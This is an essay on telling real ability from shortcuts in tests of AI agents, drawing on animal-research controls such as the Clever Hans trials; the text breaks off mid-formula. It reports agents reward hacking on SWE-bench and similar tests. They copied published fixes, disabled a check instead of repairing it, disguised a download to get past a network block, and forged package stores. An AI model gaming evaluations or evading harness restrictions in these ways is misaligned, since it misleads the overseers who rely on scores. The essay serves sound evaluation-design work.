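# Telling real ability from shortcuts in tests of AI agents: what the controls of animal research can show

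## What a passing score leaves open

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or files. Developers and governments learn what agents can do mainly through agentic evaluations, tests in which an agent acts in an environment and receives a score for the outcome. People usually take a high score to mean that the agent has an ability. Psychologists who study animals draw the same inference when an animal succeeds at a task, and they have been working out when to trust it for more than a century.

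Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. It checked names against a text pattern ending in a dollar sign, which in the programming language Python also matches just before a final line break. Django's programmers fixed the bug by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. The bug later became one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents repair real bugs in open-source software. An agent might get the bug report, work for a few minutes and hand in a changed file that passes every test.

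Perhaps the agent can fix bugs. If so, it found the rule, understood why the dollar sign allowed the line break, and chose a pattern that would not. But it may instead have used a cue, meaning information that gives the answer away. The repaired file has been on the public web for years, and the agent could have fetched it and copied the corrected line. It may have worked by trial and error, changing the pattern until the code gave the right result, without understanding why. Or it may have recalled the fix from its training.

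There is direct evidence of recall on this task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a probe in which Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the task's identification number, produced details of the bug report and the fix, including the line numbers of the change. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic did much the same on other tasks. As for cues, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched the records of its own tests in 2025 and found OpenAI's model o3 downloading the latest version of the function it was supposed to repair. The search also found crude trial and error on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles that each hide a secret string. Every model guessed at the string on at least one puzzle, though no guess succeeded.

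The share of passes that come about in these ways depends heavily on the model and the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, the summary of CAISI's search, put successes through newer code at 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified, and called the figure a lower bound. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor, had an AI auditor read 731 runs of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same kind. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix. The two figures come from different models, tests and detection methods, so they can't be used to infer a trend, but they make it hard to assume without checking that the share is negligible. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the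 institute's capability evaluations.

### From task to score

The software that runs such a test is the harness. It supplies the environment, the tools, the network access and the scoring. For a SWE-bench task, the harness sets up a copy of the project as it stood before the fix and gives the agent the bug report. The agent then repeatedly issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, such as opening a file, running a program or editing a line. When the agent stops, the harness applies the agent's changes and runs two groups of tests that were hidden from the agent. The research group Epoch AI describes them as "Fail-to-Pass" tests, which failed because of the bug and should now succeed, and "Pass-to-Pass" tests, which succeeded before and should still do so. The second group catches repairs that break something else. If every test succeeds, the scorer, the part of the harness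 that turns the agent's result into a score, records a pass.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace of a run from its outcome. The trace is the full record of the agent's messages, commands and results. The outcome is the state the agent leaves behind. If an agent says it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Scorers for coding tasks mostly check the outcome, which is sensible because an agent's announcement doesn't prove that the task was done. But all four routes to the Django fix end in the same changed line, so a scorer that checks only that line cannot distinguish them.

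An agent can also pass without fixing the bug. CAISI gave OpenAI's o4-mini a bug in which a built-in check failed under certain conditions, and the bug report suggested how to remove the cause. The model passed by switching the check off instead. Other tests check too little to detect an incomplete repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) found such tests in 4.1% of SWE-bench Pro tasks when AI agents did most of the checking, and in 9.4% when software engineers did it. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) had maintainers of open-source projects review patches by five AI models, and found that they would not accept many of the patches that had passed the tests (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code). A passing score therefore has at least the four explanations already given, and there may be others.

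A question with a fixed answer gives a model far less to work with. The model has the wording of the question and whatever it learned in training, it answers once, and the scoring happens somewhere it cannot reach. Recall is a serious worry there, and so are hints in the wording, but the list is fairly short. An agent has more ways in:

- Files may hold the answer by accident. CAISI's agents came across a Cybench solution in a configuration file that nobody had meant to expose.
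- The network may hold it too. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough of a Cybench puzzle and searched it for the letters with which the secret string begins.
- Tools let an agent produce the result that the scorer checks for by some route the designers did not think of. In one CAISI test GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a specific weakness so as to hang a server. It sent the server endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the scorer counted that as a success.
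- Feedback makes trial and error pay. An agent that can run its code after every change does not need to be right the first time.

CAISI's *Background* page singles out the ability to write and run code because it is so flexible that designers can't list in advance everything an agent might do with it.

None of these actions is illegitimate in itself. The target ability is what testers say a score measures, and a shortcut is a way to get a high score that does not need that ability. Downloading the repaired file in the Django task is a shortcut if the testers say the task measures skill at finding and repairing faults, but not if they say it measures how well an agent with web access keeps a company's software up to date. A sensible employee doing that job would download the file too. Jain concedes that some tests are meant to measure how agents use everything around a codebase, and that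 open access is a problem only when it "changes what the score means".

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The term applies even if the system has no bad intent. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the gap between what a task should measure and how the testers built it, and CAISI adds that the evaluator's intent decides what counts as cheating, whether or not the model understood the rules. The same reasoning can cast doubt on a failing score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a simulated flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the score is meant to measure how well the agent follows the policy or how well it serves the customer.

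Recall is harder to classify as real ability or a shortcut. A programmer's knowledge of how Python treats a dollar sign is part of the ability being tested, but having memorized this one fix is not, at least in the sense the testers care about. Many cases fall between the two.

### A dog at a gate

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan described a fox terrier named Tony who could let himself out into the road. Tony lifted the latch of the garden gate with his head and waited for the gate to swing open. Morgan wrote that a passer-by might well suppose the dog saw what he wanted and how to get it.

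Morgan had watched the habit form. At first Tony ran up and down a low wall beside the gate for three or four minutes, pushing his head out between the iron bars in different places to look at the road. He had no special interest in the gate. Eventually he happened to put his head out beneath the latch, which lifted it. He pulled back and began to look out somewhere else before he noticed the gate swinging open and bolted. From then on, Morgan waited each time for Tony to lift the latch himself. Tony put his head in the wrong places less and less often, but he took nearly three weeks and about a dozen outings to learn to go straight to the right one. Morgan concluded that Tony never had "the faintest notion" why looking out at that spot led to the road.

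In his later book *The Animal Mind*, Morgan concluded that a single observation, however careful, is not enough to interpret what an animal does. He added that Tony always lifted the latch with the back of his head and would not use his muzzle even for biscuits, which supports Morgan's reading. A dog that knew the latch had to go up could presumably have lifted it either way.

Morgan called this kind of learning trial and error, a term he used in another chapter of the *Introduction* about how Tony carried a heavy stick. Edward Thorndike studied it in cats shut in puzzle boxes. Morgan also gave the field its best-known rule, which psychologists call Morgan's Canon. It forbids crediting an animal's action to a higher mental process when a lower one can fairly account for it. Morgan allowed the higher interpretation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher process, though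 people often leave out this proviso. He did not defend the rule by claiming that simple explanations tend to be true. He pointed out that a sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler origin for the canyon of the Colorado than ages of erosion, and geologists still prefer erosion. Philosophers have since criticised the Canon heavily, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the ability.

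It cannot settle which explanation is right in a given case. Morgan needed an experiment for that, so he ran one with a rubber ball. He threw it into a corner, always so that it bounced left, and by the fourth day Tony had learned to take a short cut and meet it. On the fifth day Morgan threw it against the other wall, so that it bounced right. Tony should have run right if he understood how a ball rebounds, and left as before if he had only learned a route. He ran left and did not find the ball for eleven minutes. Three more throws gave similar results.

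The second wall was a control, meaning a comparison condition for which rival explanations predict different results. On the first four days, understanding and habit both predicted that the dog would catch the ball, so his catching it did not support one over the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* quotes the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson as saying that, to identify the mental state behind an action, a researcher has to find out what the animal would have done if the circumstances had differed in specified ways.

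We can analyze the Django pass the same way. Assume for simplicity that the pass has only one explanation, and suppose the testers run the agent again under three changed conditions.

| Explanation of the pass | Web and project history closed | One attempt, no feedback | Similar new bug, later than the training data, with no published fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | passes | passes | passes |
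| Cue-reading | fails | passes | fails |
| Trial and error | passes | fails | passes |
| Recall | passes | passes | fails |

No single column of the table separates all four. A failure on the new bug fits both recall and cue-reading, because a fix that does not exist yet can be neither remembered nor looked up. The condition with the web closed distinguishes the two. When testers use many tasks instead of one, they compare scores. The score gap is the score with a shortcut available minus the score on the same tasks without it. Real agents fit the table less neatly. They may half remember a fix and work out the rest by experiment. Even an able agent may lose points under the first two conditions, because good programmers also read documentation and run code.

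### From animals to language models

AI researchers have borrowed from this tradition before. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated arena in which a simple agent, a sphere that can roll and turn, looks for food among walls, ramps and boxes. The agent faced 300 tests modelled on animal experiments, which the organisers of the accompanying competition kept secret so that nobody could train on them. Beyret and colleagues took three requirements from animal research. The subject must already have the basic functions the task presupposes, such as moving and wanting the food. Success must require the skill under study. And the experimenter must remove or control whatever else could produce success, such as smells that let a rat find the food in a maze without remembering the route. In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared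 AI systems with children aged six to ten on tests from this collection. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were better at harder tasks such as keeping track of hidden objects.

Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) made the broader proposal in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. It sets out five principles of animal research for people who test large language models, the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots and agents. One is to design control conditions with an adversarial attitude, meaning that researchers should look for other explanations of their own results and build a condition to test each. The paper's example is a 1967 experiment by Farrer, in which chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Further conditions showed that they had learned 17 separate rules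 about which picture to choose when, instead of learning to match.

A related principle is to check that performance holds up when the stimuli vary. To test whether macaques can judge number, Brannon and Terrace used seven sets of images, so that the monkeys could not succeed by comparing dot size or total dark area. Rane and colleagues also ask researchers to study the types of failure as well as the success rate, because a surprising mistake can reveal more than an expected success.

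The other two principles concern what a researcher may conclude. One is to distinguish a behaviour from the mechanism that produces it. Adult meerkats bring injured prey to their pups and do so less as the pups grow, which looks like teaching, but nobody has shown that the adults represent what the pups know. Biologists can call this "functional" teaching without making a claim about the mechanism. The last principle is to fit the test to the animal and note the animal's limitations. An animal can fail because it is afraid of the apparatus or cannot see it well, and a researcher can learn nothing about the ability from that kind of failure.

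*Position* applies the principles to OpenAI's GPT-4o, testing whether it can infer that A is bigger than C if A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The model was right 97% of the time when animal names were listed in order of size, and 78% of the time when the order was reversed, so that the list contradicted the animals' real sizes. When it had to learn an order of neutral words from a series of right and wrong answers, as a pigeon would, it scored 40% on new pairs, which is about chance. GPT-4o is far behind current models, so these figures don't show what current models can do, but the test design is still usable.

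Rane and colleagues acknowledge the objection that language models depend so much on language and huge amounts of data that methods made for animals may not suit them. They reply that these methods already work across very different species, but grant that the results may be less interesting than they hope. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends a similar list in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the published version of Mitchell's 2025 keynote at the NeurIPS conference. Mitchell says that perhaps the most important item on the list is the search for alternative strategies, and that AI evaluation has largely ignored this search. One of Mitchell's examples is Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's faces.

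Both proposals concern language models in general, and most of their examples are puzzles answered in text, where the experimenter writes the prompt and so decides everything the model sees. Applying the principles to agents in environments is a further step. Animal-AI did test agents in an environment, but its arena contained only what the designers had put there, with no web to search and no scoring code within reach. An agent working on a real software project chooses what to look at, and its surroundings contain many things that nobody put there on purpose. Before its testers can say which explanations a given condition rules out, they have to find out what the agent can look up and what it can change during the run.

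## Removing the cue

A subject that succeeds by reading a cue should fail once the cue is gone. The best-known subject of this kind of test was Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 was answering questions about arithmetic, spelling, music and the calendar by tapping his right forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him with counting frames and letter tables. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, thirteen men, including a circus manager, examined the case and found no trick. The psychologist Carl Stumpf then began a longer investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments.

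### Questioners who did not know the answer

If nobody present knows the answer to a question, only the horse can supply it. People had occasionally tried this on Hans before, and he had failed, but a single failure could be blamed on tiredness or confusion at the odd procedure. To deal with such excuses, Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody did. Tiredness would then have affected both kinds of trial about equally.

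For the reading test, Pfungst used numbered cards. In one series, von Osten asked the questions. When nobody had seen the card, Hans tapped 14 for an 8, 8 for a 4 and later 17 for a 10. Each time, he tapped the right number once von Osten knew it. Over all the card trials, Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number and 8% of the 49 where nobody did.

In the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 out of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the sum, he got 29 out of 31. In the spelling test, Pfungst knew the positions of only two letters, "a" and "s", in the table Hans used. Hans got those two letters right and every other letter wrong.

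Pfungst summed up his results as 90 to 100% correct when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% when the questioner did not, but two of his own results exceed that 10%. In one test, someone told Hans a number or a weekday, and a questioner who had not heard it then came in and asked for it. Hans was right 2 times in 10, and one of those two answers was three, which he tended to tap whatever the question. On calendar questions he was right 4 times in 14, but Pfungst found that the horse's keeper had been standing by and knew which weekdays those dates fell on. Hans also failed on more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out. These exceptions are therefore weak evidence that Hans could answer by himself, but the calendar series shows that keeping the questioner ignorant may not remove the cue if someone else present knows the answer.

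Animal researchers still have to guard against unintentional cueing. Beran (2012), in *Did you ever hear the one about the horse that could count?*, complains about studies in which one person sets up the trial, watches the animal choose and records the choice. Some of these researchers write that the experimenter looked straight ahead and gave no cues. Beran replies that nobody can know this about themselves, as the case of Hans showed. As a student, Beran helped test chimpanzees that matched numerals to dots on a computer screen, and was told never to look at the screen while the animals worked. At a minimum, Beran wants control trials in which cueing is impossible, so that researchers can compare performance when cues are possible and when they are not.

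### Blinders, large and small

The trials without knowledge proved that Hans depended on something in his surroundings, but did not identify it. Von Osten believed that Hans's hearing was sharp enough to pick up a question spoken inwardly, and he had an experiment to prove it. In 20 trials he blocked the supposed sound, for instance by putting lined muffs over the horse's ears, and 95% of the answers were wrong. In 28 trials he left a path for it, and every answer was right.

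Von Osten's explanation for this huge difference between the two conditions was wrong. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers with the sound blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question. Pfungst attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten expected the horse to fail without sound and behaved differently as a result. Testers who remove one thing can easily change something else too, and if the score falls, they cannot tell from that alone which change mattered.

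To test whether Hans needed to see the questioner, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square. The questioner stood to the right of the horse, where Hans could hear him but not see him, and asked for a number. He then stepped forward into view and asked again. Hans strained so hard to see round the blinders that Pfungst could not always tell whether he had seen the questioner, so Pfungst added a third category, "undecided". The results differed greatly from those of the same kind of trial he had run earlier with smaller blinders.

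| | Questioner seen | Questioner not seen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large blinders, 102 trials | 89% of 56 correct | 6% of 35 correct | 18% of 11 correct |
| Small blinders, 108 trials | 82% of 44 correct | 24% of 25 correct | 72% of 39 correct |

In Pfungst's trials with the large blinders, Hans failed when he could not see the questioner. When the questioner stepped into view during the same set of trials, Hans was right 89% of the time, even though he was still wearing the blinders. Discomfort from the blinders therefore does not explain his failures.

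The check shows that Hans could tap and could follow a visible questioner while wearing blinders, but not that he could have done arithmetic in them, if he had known any. He was also plainly agitated when he could not see the questioner, so the blinders or the agitation might explain why he failed. Neither can explain his failure in the trials where the questioner did not know the answer, because there he wore nothing unusual and had the questioner in full view. Pfungst then traced the cue to tiny, involuntary movements of the questioner's head, and confirmed it by making the movements on purpose.

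The small blinders are the more instructive case for test designers. Von Osten doubted that Hans would put up with large ones. Those he agreed to were too small, and they stuck out at a wide angle because he had cut the straps, so they covered only the rear part of the horse's field of view. In more than a third of the trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had peered over the edge. Hans was right in about 6 of the 25 "not seen" trials and 28 of the 39 "undecided" ones. If Pfungst had counted both groups as trials without the cue, as von Osten did, Hans would have been right in about 34 of 64, or 53%.

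A horse that guesses how often to tap will not be right half the time, so the pooled figure would have suggested that Hans could calculate without seeing anyone, though somewhat less well than usual. People would no doubt have blamed the blinders for the difference. This is roughly what happened. Schillings, a zoologist who often showed the horse to visitors, got 50% correct with the small blinders, and in December 1904 a Berlin newspaper told its readers that Hans still answered correctly with blinders on. Pfungst avoided the mistake by recording, for each trial, whether the blinders had kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Even so, the 24% in the "not seen" column is four times the figure for the large blinders, which suggests that Hans had seen the questioner in a few of those trials as well.

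### The score gap in a coding test

With agents, testers can make the same comparison between scores. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, write the score gap as

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

where *S*(exploit) is the score with the shortcut and *S*(intended) the score without it. For Hans and the number cards, *G* is 98 minus 8, or 90 percentage points. A gap near zero means that the shortcut made no difference to the score, either because the agent ignored it or because it would have succeeded anyway.

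Jain's study for Cursor, from June 2026 according to Rogero's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), is a good example of how to measure a shortcut. Jain's auditor found two main ways in which Opus 4.8, running at its maximum effort setting, obtained known fixes on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of all runs, the model found the accepted change or the repaired file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the project's history in git, a program that programmers use to record every change to a project. Cursor's copies of the projects still contained changes made after the bug report, including the fix. The maintainers of the original SWE-bench had since removed these later changes from their copies, but Cursor's copies were older.

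Jain therefore built a stricter harness that closed both routes. Before the agent starts, the harness replaces the git history with a single entry, the project as it stands. It restores the real history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. It also blocks all network connections by default, except through a proxy, a program that lets the agent download software packages from an approved list of registries. Jain then ran the models again and compared the scores.

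| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard harness | SWE-bench Pro, strict harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard harness | SWE-bench Multilingual, strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | | less than 1 point lower | 76.3% | 76.1% |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar test with bugs in several programming languages, the choice of harness changes the models' ranking. Composer 2.5 beats Opus 4.6 by about three points when the harness allows lookups and loses by more than four when it does not. A customer who relied on the standard score would choose the model that did worse at finding fixes without help.

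Cursor sells a coding agent and tested its own model, Composer 2.5, alongside its rivals' models. Composer's gap on SWE-bench Pro, 20.7 points, was the largest in the study, and it is hard to see why Cursor would have invented a result that made its own model look bad. But Jain also recommends tests built from code that is not public and gives Cursor's CursorBench as the example, so the company gains something if people lose faith in public tests.

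The size of a gap also depends on how the model is run. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 lost between 4 and 5 points at its three lower effort settings and 8 or 9 at the two highest. Jain found more attempts at reward hacking when the instructions told the model to keep working without stopping. Testers should therefore be careful about applying a gap measured with one model, setting and harness to another.

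### Fixes the agent could have found by itself

In the Cursor figures, sealing the harness lowered the Opus score by less than the audit might suggest. The auditor concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, which is about 55 points of the 87.1% score. If all of those successes had depended on retrieval, the score should have fallen to about 32%, but it fell by only 14 points, to about 73%.

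Out of every 100 tasks, with everything open, Opus solved about 55 by retrieving the fix and 32 without retrieving it, and failed 13. In the strict harness it solved 73. If it still solved the same 32 and failed the same 13, the other 41 successes came from the 55 tasks on which it had earlier retrieved the fix. In that case, Opus could have solved about three quarters of those 55 tasks without retrieving the fix.

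The estimate assumes that the sealed agent got the same results as before on the other 45 tasks, but agents do not always get the same result twice. Suppose the sealed agent solved all 45, both the 32 it had solved honestly and the 13 it had failed. The remaining 28 of its 73 successes would still have to come from the 55 tasks whose answers it had retrieved. So even in this extreme case, it could solve about half of those tasks without retrieval. The sealed agent may instead have failed some of the 32, because the strict harness also removed documentation and other ordinary help. In that case the share is higher than three quarters.

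The calculation also assumes that the auditor, which read the runs without seeing whether they had passed, identified retrieval correctly. If it labeled too many tasks as retrieval, and the true number was 40 instead of 55, the share would drop to about 65%. The calculation further assumes that the strict harness kept the answers out.

A more direct check supports the general picture. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a repaired version of the test, made by engineers at Scale AI and Reflection AI. While repairing it, the engineers found that an unnamed frontier model had copied the published fix verbatim from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it had solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of the 351 (68%). The comparison follows the same tasks across both conditions, so nobody has to infer which ones the model could still solve. The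 114 tasks it no longer solved make up about 16% of the whole test, close to the 14 points that Opus 4.8 lost in the Cursor study.

Some of those 114 may have failed by bad luck. Dan and colleagues also report figures from *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same test. After this repair blocked the leaks, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 of its failures became passes. The 15 give a rough idea of how often a result changes for reasons unrelated to the leaks, and they are few compared with the 186.

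In the Cursor study, the 63% shows how the agent got its fixes, while the 14 points measure how much its score depended on getting them that way. Quoting only the 63% makes Opus look like Hans, who got almost nothing right when he couldn't see his questioner. But readers who see only the 14 points will miss that more than half of the successful runs contain no direct evidence of skill at repairing bugs.

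Even the 14 points may not all reflect missing ability. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 141 of the 731 tasks, mainly because the hidden tests required something that the instructions never mentioned. In one of these, the agent had to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instructions led agents to report an application as "Sample.app", but the test accepted only "Sample" because the original programmer had happened to remove the ending. An agent that has looked up the original fix knows to do this, while even a very good programmer who hasn't seen it will probably fail, so the score gap on such tasks measures access to an arbitrary detail.

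The results are quite different on the repaired test. Dan and colleagues blocked the agent's network access except to the model that drives it, and Claude Opus 5, a newer model than the one Jain studied, solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. It also seems to have looked things up less often. When the network was left open for comparison, it contacted code-hosting sites in 5% of its runs and downloaded the task's own project in 25 of the 642.

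However, neither study can show that a model is able to fix these bugs, only that the fixes are within its reach. The bugs and their fixes were public before developers trained these models, and blocking the network doesn't remove what a model remembers. Dan and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of the fixes that models still produce with the network blocked may be recalled, and finding out how many requires a different control.

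### A gap without a seal

Shao and colleagues report a much larger gap on Frontier Science, a set of research problems from OpenAI. Agents can often find the paper a problem comes from and copy the solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores differed by 0.447 between runs with the source and runs without it.

This would mean that agents depend on looking things up far more in research problems than in bug repair, but only if the source was actually taken away, and it is unclear whether it was. Shao and colleagues call the figure a comparison with source-free runs on the same tasks, but it also exactly equals the difference between two averages they give for the runs they audited, 0.850 for those that closely matched the source paper and 0.403 for the rest. If the figure comes from those averages, they sorted the runs by what the agent had done and did not run the agent again without access.

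Sorting runs by whether the agent found the paper gives weaker evidence than sealing the harness so that it can't. Pfungst decided when the questioner would step into the horse's view, but in a sorted comparison the agent decides when to use the source. The runs in which it finds the paper may also differ in other ways, such as having easier problems or the agent working longer. The 0.447 could therefore overestimate or underestimate how much a sealed harness would lower the agent's score. A rerun with the papers out of reach would measure this directly.

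### What else a seal removes

Just as blinders block a horse's view of everything on that side, a closed network blocks much more than answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give figures that show this in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They tested an agent called Tongyi Deep Research, which searches the web and reads pages before it answers, on several sets of medical questions. They ran it with and without web search and checked whether the pages it had opened contained both the question and its answer.

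| Question set | With web search | Without web search | Questions with a leaked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 87.3% | 72.5% | 507 of 2,089 |
| MedXpertQA | 40.6% | 28.5% | 23 of 2,450 |

The two gaps are similar, about 15 points on MedMCQA and 12 on MedXpertQA. On MedMCQA the agent came across leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions, so leaks could explain the whole gap. On MedXpertQA it came across them for only 23 questions, fewer than 1%. Even if every one of those leaks had turned a failure into a success, together they would explain only about one of the 12 points. The detector that Wang and colleagues used does miss some leaks (it caught 83% of them on another, hand-checked question set), but it would have to miss nearly all of them to change the conclusion. Most of the MedXpertQA gap probably reflects the loss of ordinary, legitimate research. Treating the whole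 gap as a measure of cheating would overstate the cheating by a factor of about ten.

Blocking fewer sites leaves an agent more of its tools than a broad block does, but it also lets some answers through. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a study in which Scale AI found models looking up the answers to test questions. When Scale AI blocked a single site, Hugging Face, which hosted many of the tests, performance fell by about 15%. The models could still search the rest of the web, so the drop more plausibly came from losing access to the leaked answers. But answers also appear on other sites. In one of the runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent took its answer from a page on the homework site Chegg.

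Package registries fall between the two. Agents that repair software often need to install other software first, and NIST explains that CAISI had left the internet open on SWE-bench Verified for this reason. But the project with the bug may itself be a published package, in which case its latest release contains the fix. NIST lists installing newer versions through package managers among the ways agents had obtained solutions. Jain's strict harness allowed downloads from approved registries, and Jain calls the restriction a best-effort control. If any agents got fixes from those registries, much as a horse might see past the edge of a small blinder, the strict scores are too high and the true gaps are larger than the published ones.

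Agents do not always give up when a route is closed. According to Rogero, Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions while training a coding model, and the agents tried other commands to get round the block. Dan and colleagues saw Google's Gemini disguise a download request as traffic to its own model, the only traffic that the harness allowed, but the harness blocked it. Another behaviour appeared only after they had closed the network. When agents could not download software that the project needed, a few forged it, for instance by editing the local store of downloaded packages so that the software seemed to be there. These runs passed when the scorer worked in the agent's own environment, but failed when Dan and colleagues moved the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project and ran the tests again.

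Some cues are in the task instructions, where a firewall can't block them. Dan and colleagues found 22 tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests. One set of instructions specified which block of code to change in which function. The engineers had to rewrite the instructions to describe only how the program should behave.

These are reasons to keep Pfungst's third category. After a sealed run, testers can search the trace for signs that information got in anyway, such as a request that returned content or a newly installed version of the project under repair. They can then report runs with such signs separately. Counting those runs as sealed would repeat von Osten's mistake and make the agent look more able than it is.

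### Putting the information back

Pfungst could show that his blinders did no harm because in some trials the horse wore them and could still see the cue. Testers of agents have partial equivalents. The makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents at a command line, ran their tasks with plenty of spare time, processing power and memory, and then chose limits that do not affect the scores. This checks the effect of limiting resources but not of restricting information. Dan and colleagues come closer to Pfungst's control, since each of their 642 tasks was solved by at least one system under the full restrictions. The restrictions therefore made no task impossible, but they may have made many harder, particularly for the weaker agents, whose scores went down to 87.2%.

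For a full counterpart of Pfungst's check, testers could keep every restriction of the sealed harness but restore the missing information by another route. For instance, they could put the published fix in a file inside the sealed environment and tell the agent where it is. If the score returns to its old level, the agent can evidently still work in the sealed harness, edit files and hand in a result, and the earlier loss came from missing information. If the score stays low, the harness has broken something, and the score gap means very little. This check is a proposal, and its details would need trying out.

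This check would have the same weakness as the original. Copying a fix is much easier than working one out, so an agent might still manage it in an environment where honest repair had become almost impossible. Hans's defenders could have made the same complaint about the blinders, but other trials answered it by leaving the horse's view alone and removing only the questioner's knowledge. Testers of agents could similarly remove only the fix, by supplying the sealed environment with the documentation, packages and discussions that existed the day before the fix appeared. The rise in score from the bare sealed environment to this one would measure how much the agent gains from legitimate help, and any further rise with the web fully open would be a much better measure of what it gains from the leaked fix. Testers would have to assemble a snapshot for each project and check that it contained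 nothing later, which is a lot of work for 642 tasks but could be done for a sample.

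## Planting a cue

Once Pfungst knew which movements Hans was reading, he made them on purpose. When Pfungst bent forward a little, Hans began to tap, whether or not anyone had asked a question, and kept tapping until Pfungst stood up straight. Pfungst told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted to 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4, did not move until the fourteenth tap, and got 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results. With other movements, a questioner could get a yes and then a no to the same question, or make Hans bend to the ground when asked where his head was.

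The earlier trials, with blinders and with questioners who did not know the answer, showed that Hans needed a cue. The planted movements showed that the cue was enough to make him answer, even wrongly. They also narrowed down what the cue was, since a quick upward movement of the head stopped the tapping, but sideways movements and reaching into the pocket that held the carrots did not.

Pfungst's choice of 14 mattered because it made arithmetic and cue-reading predict different answers. In an ordinary demonstration, the questioner asks for 3 plus 4 and straightens up without noticing at the seventh tap, so both explanations predict seven. Both would still have predicted seven if Pfungst had straightened up on purpose at the seventh tap.

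### Cues that pay and cues that mislead

Testers of AI agents can plant a shortcut that raises the score and count how often an agent takes it. They can also plant a cue that points to a wrong answer, so that an agent fails if it follows the cue and passes if it solves the task. Most of the experiments below use the first method, and their results are easy to overinterpret.

In an invented test of 100 tasks, each task has a file that seems to contain the leaked answer. Agents A, B and C each open the file on the same 60 tasks and solve 30 of the other 40. Without the file, A and B could each solve 50 of the 60, and C could solve none. A tries to work out each answer itself and uses the file's answer only when it can't. B and C copy whatever the file contains.

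| Agent | Score with no file | Score with right answers in the file | Score with wrong answers in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, works it out first | 80 | 90 | 80 |
| Capable, copies | 80 | 90 | 30 |
| Not capable, copies | 30 | 90 | 30 |

When the file contains right answers, the testers can't tell the three agents apart, because each opened it 60 times and scored 90. They can see which agent was doing its own work only when the answers are wrong. A pass despite a false cue is therefore good evidence of ability, but a failure is weak evidence that the agent lacks it, because the capable copier fails 50 tasks it could have solved. The run with no file distinguishes the capable copier from the agent that could not solve those tasks. In the Cursor study, Opus 4.8 apparently behaved like the capable copier on many tasks, retrieving fixes it could often have found by itself.

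The same doubt applies to Hans, since a horse that could add but had learned to obey his questioner might also have tapped 14. The trials in which nobody knew the answer addressed that possibility, because Hans had no signal to obey and still got the sums wrong.

### Bait in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in small machine-learning projects. The agent gets a table of training data and a public test set, and writes a program that predicts a value for each row. It can run the scorer as often as it likes but may not change it. The shortcut raises the agent's score on the public test set but is missing from a second test set that the agent never sees.

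In the first of three families of task, the rows come from a limited number of sources, such as users or devices. The value to predict is

*y* = *β*ᵀ*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

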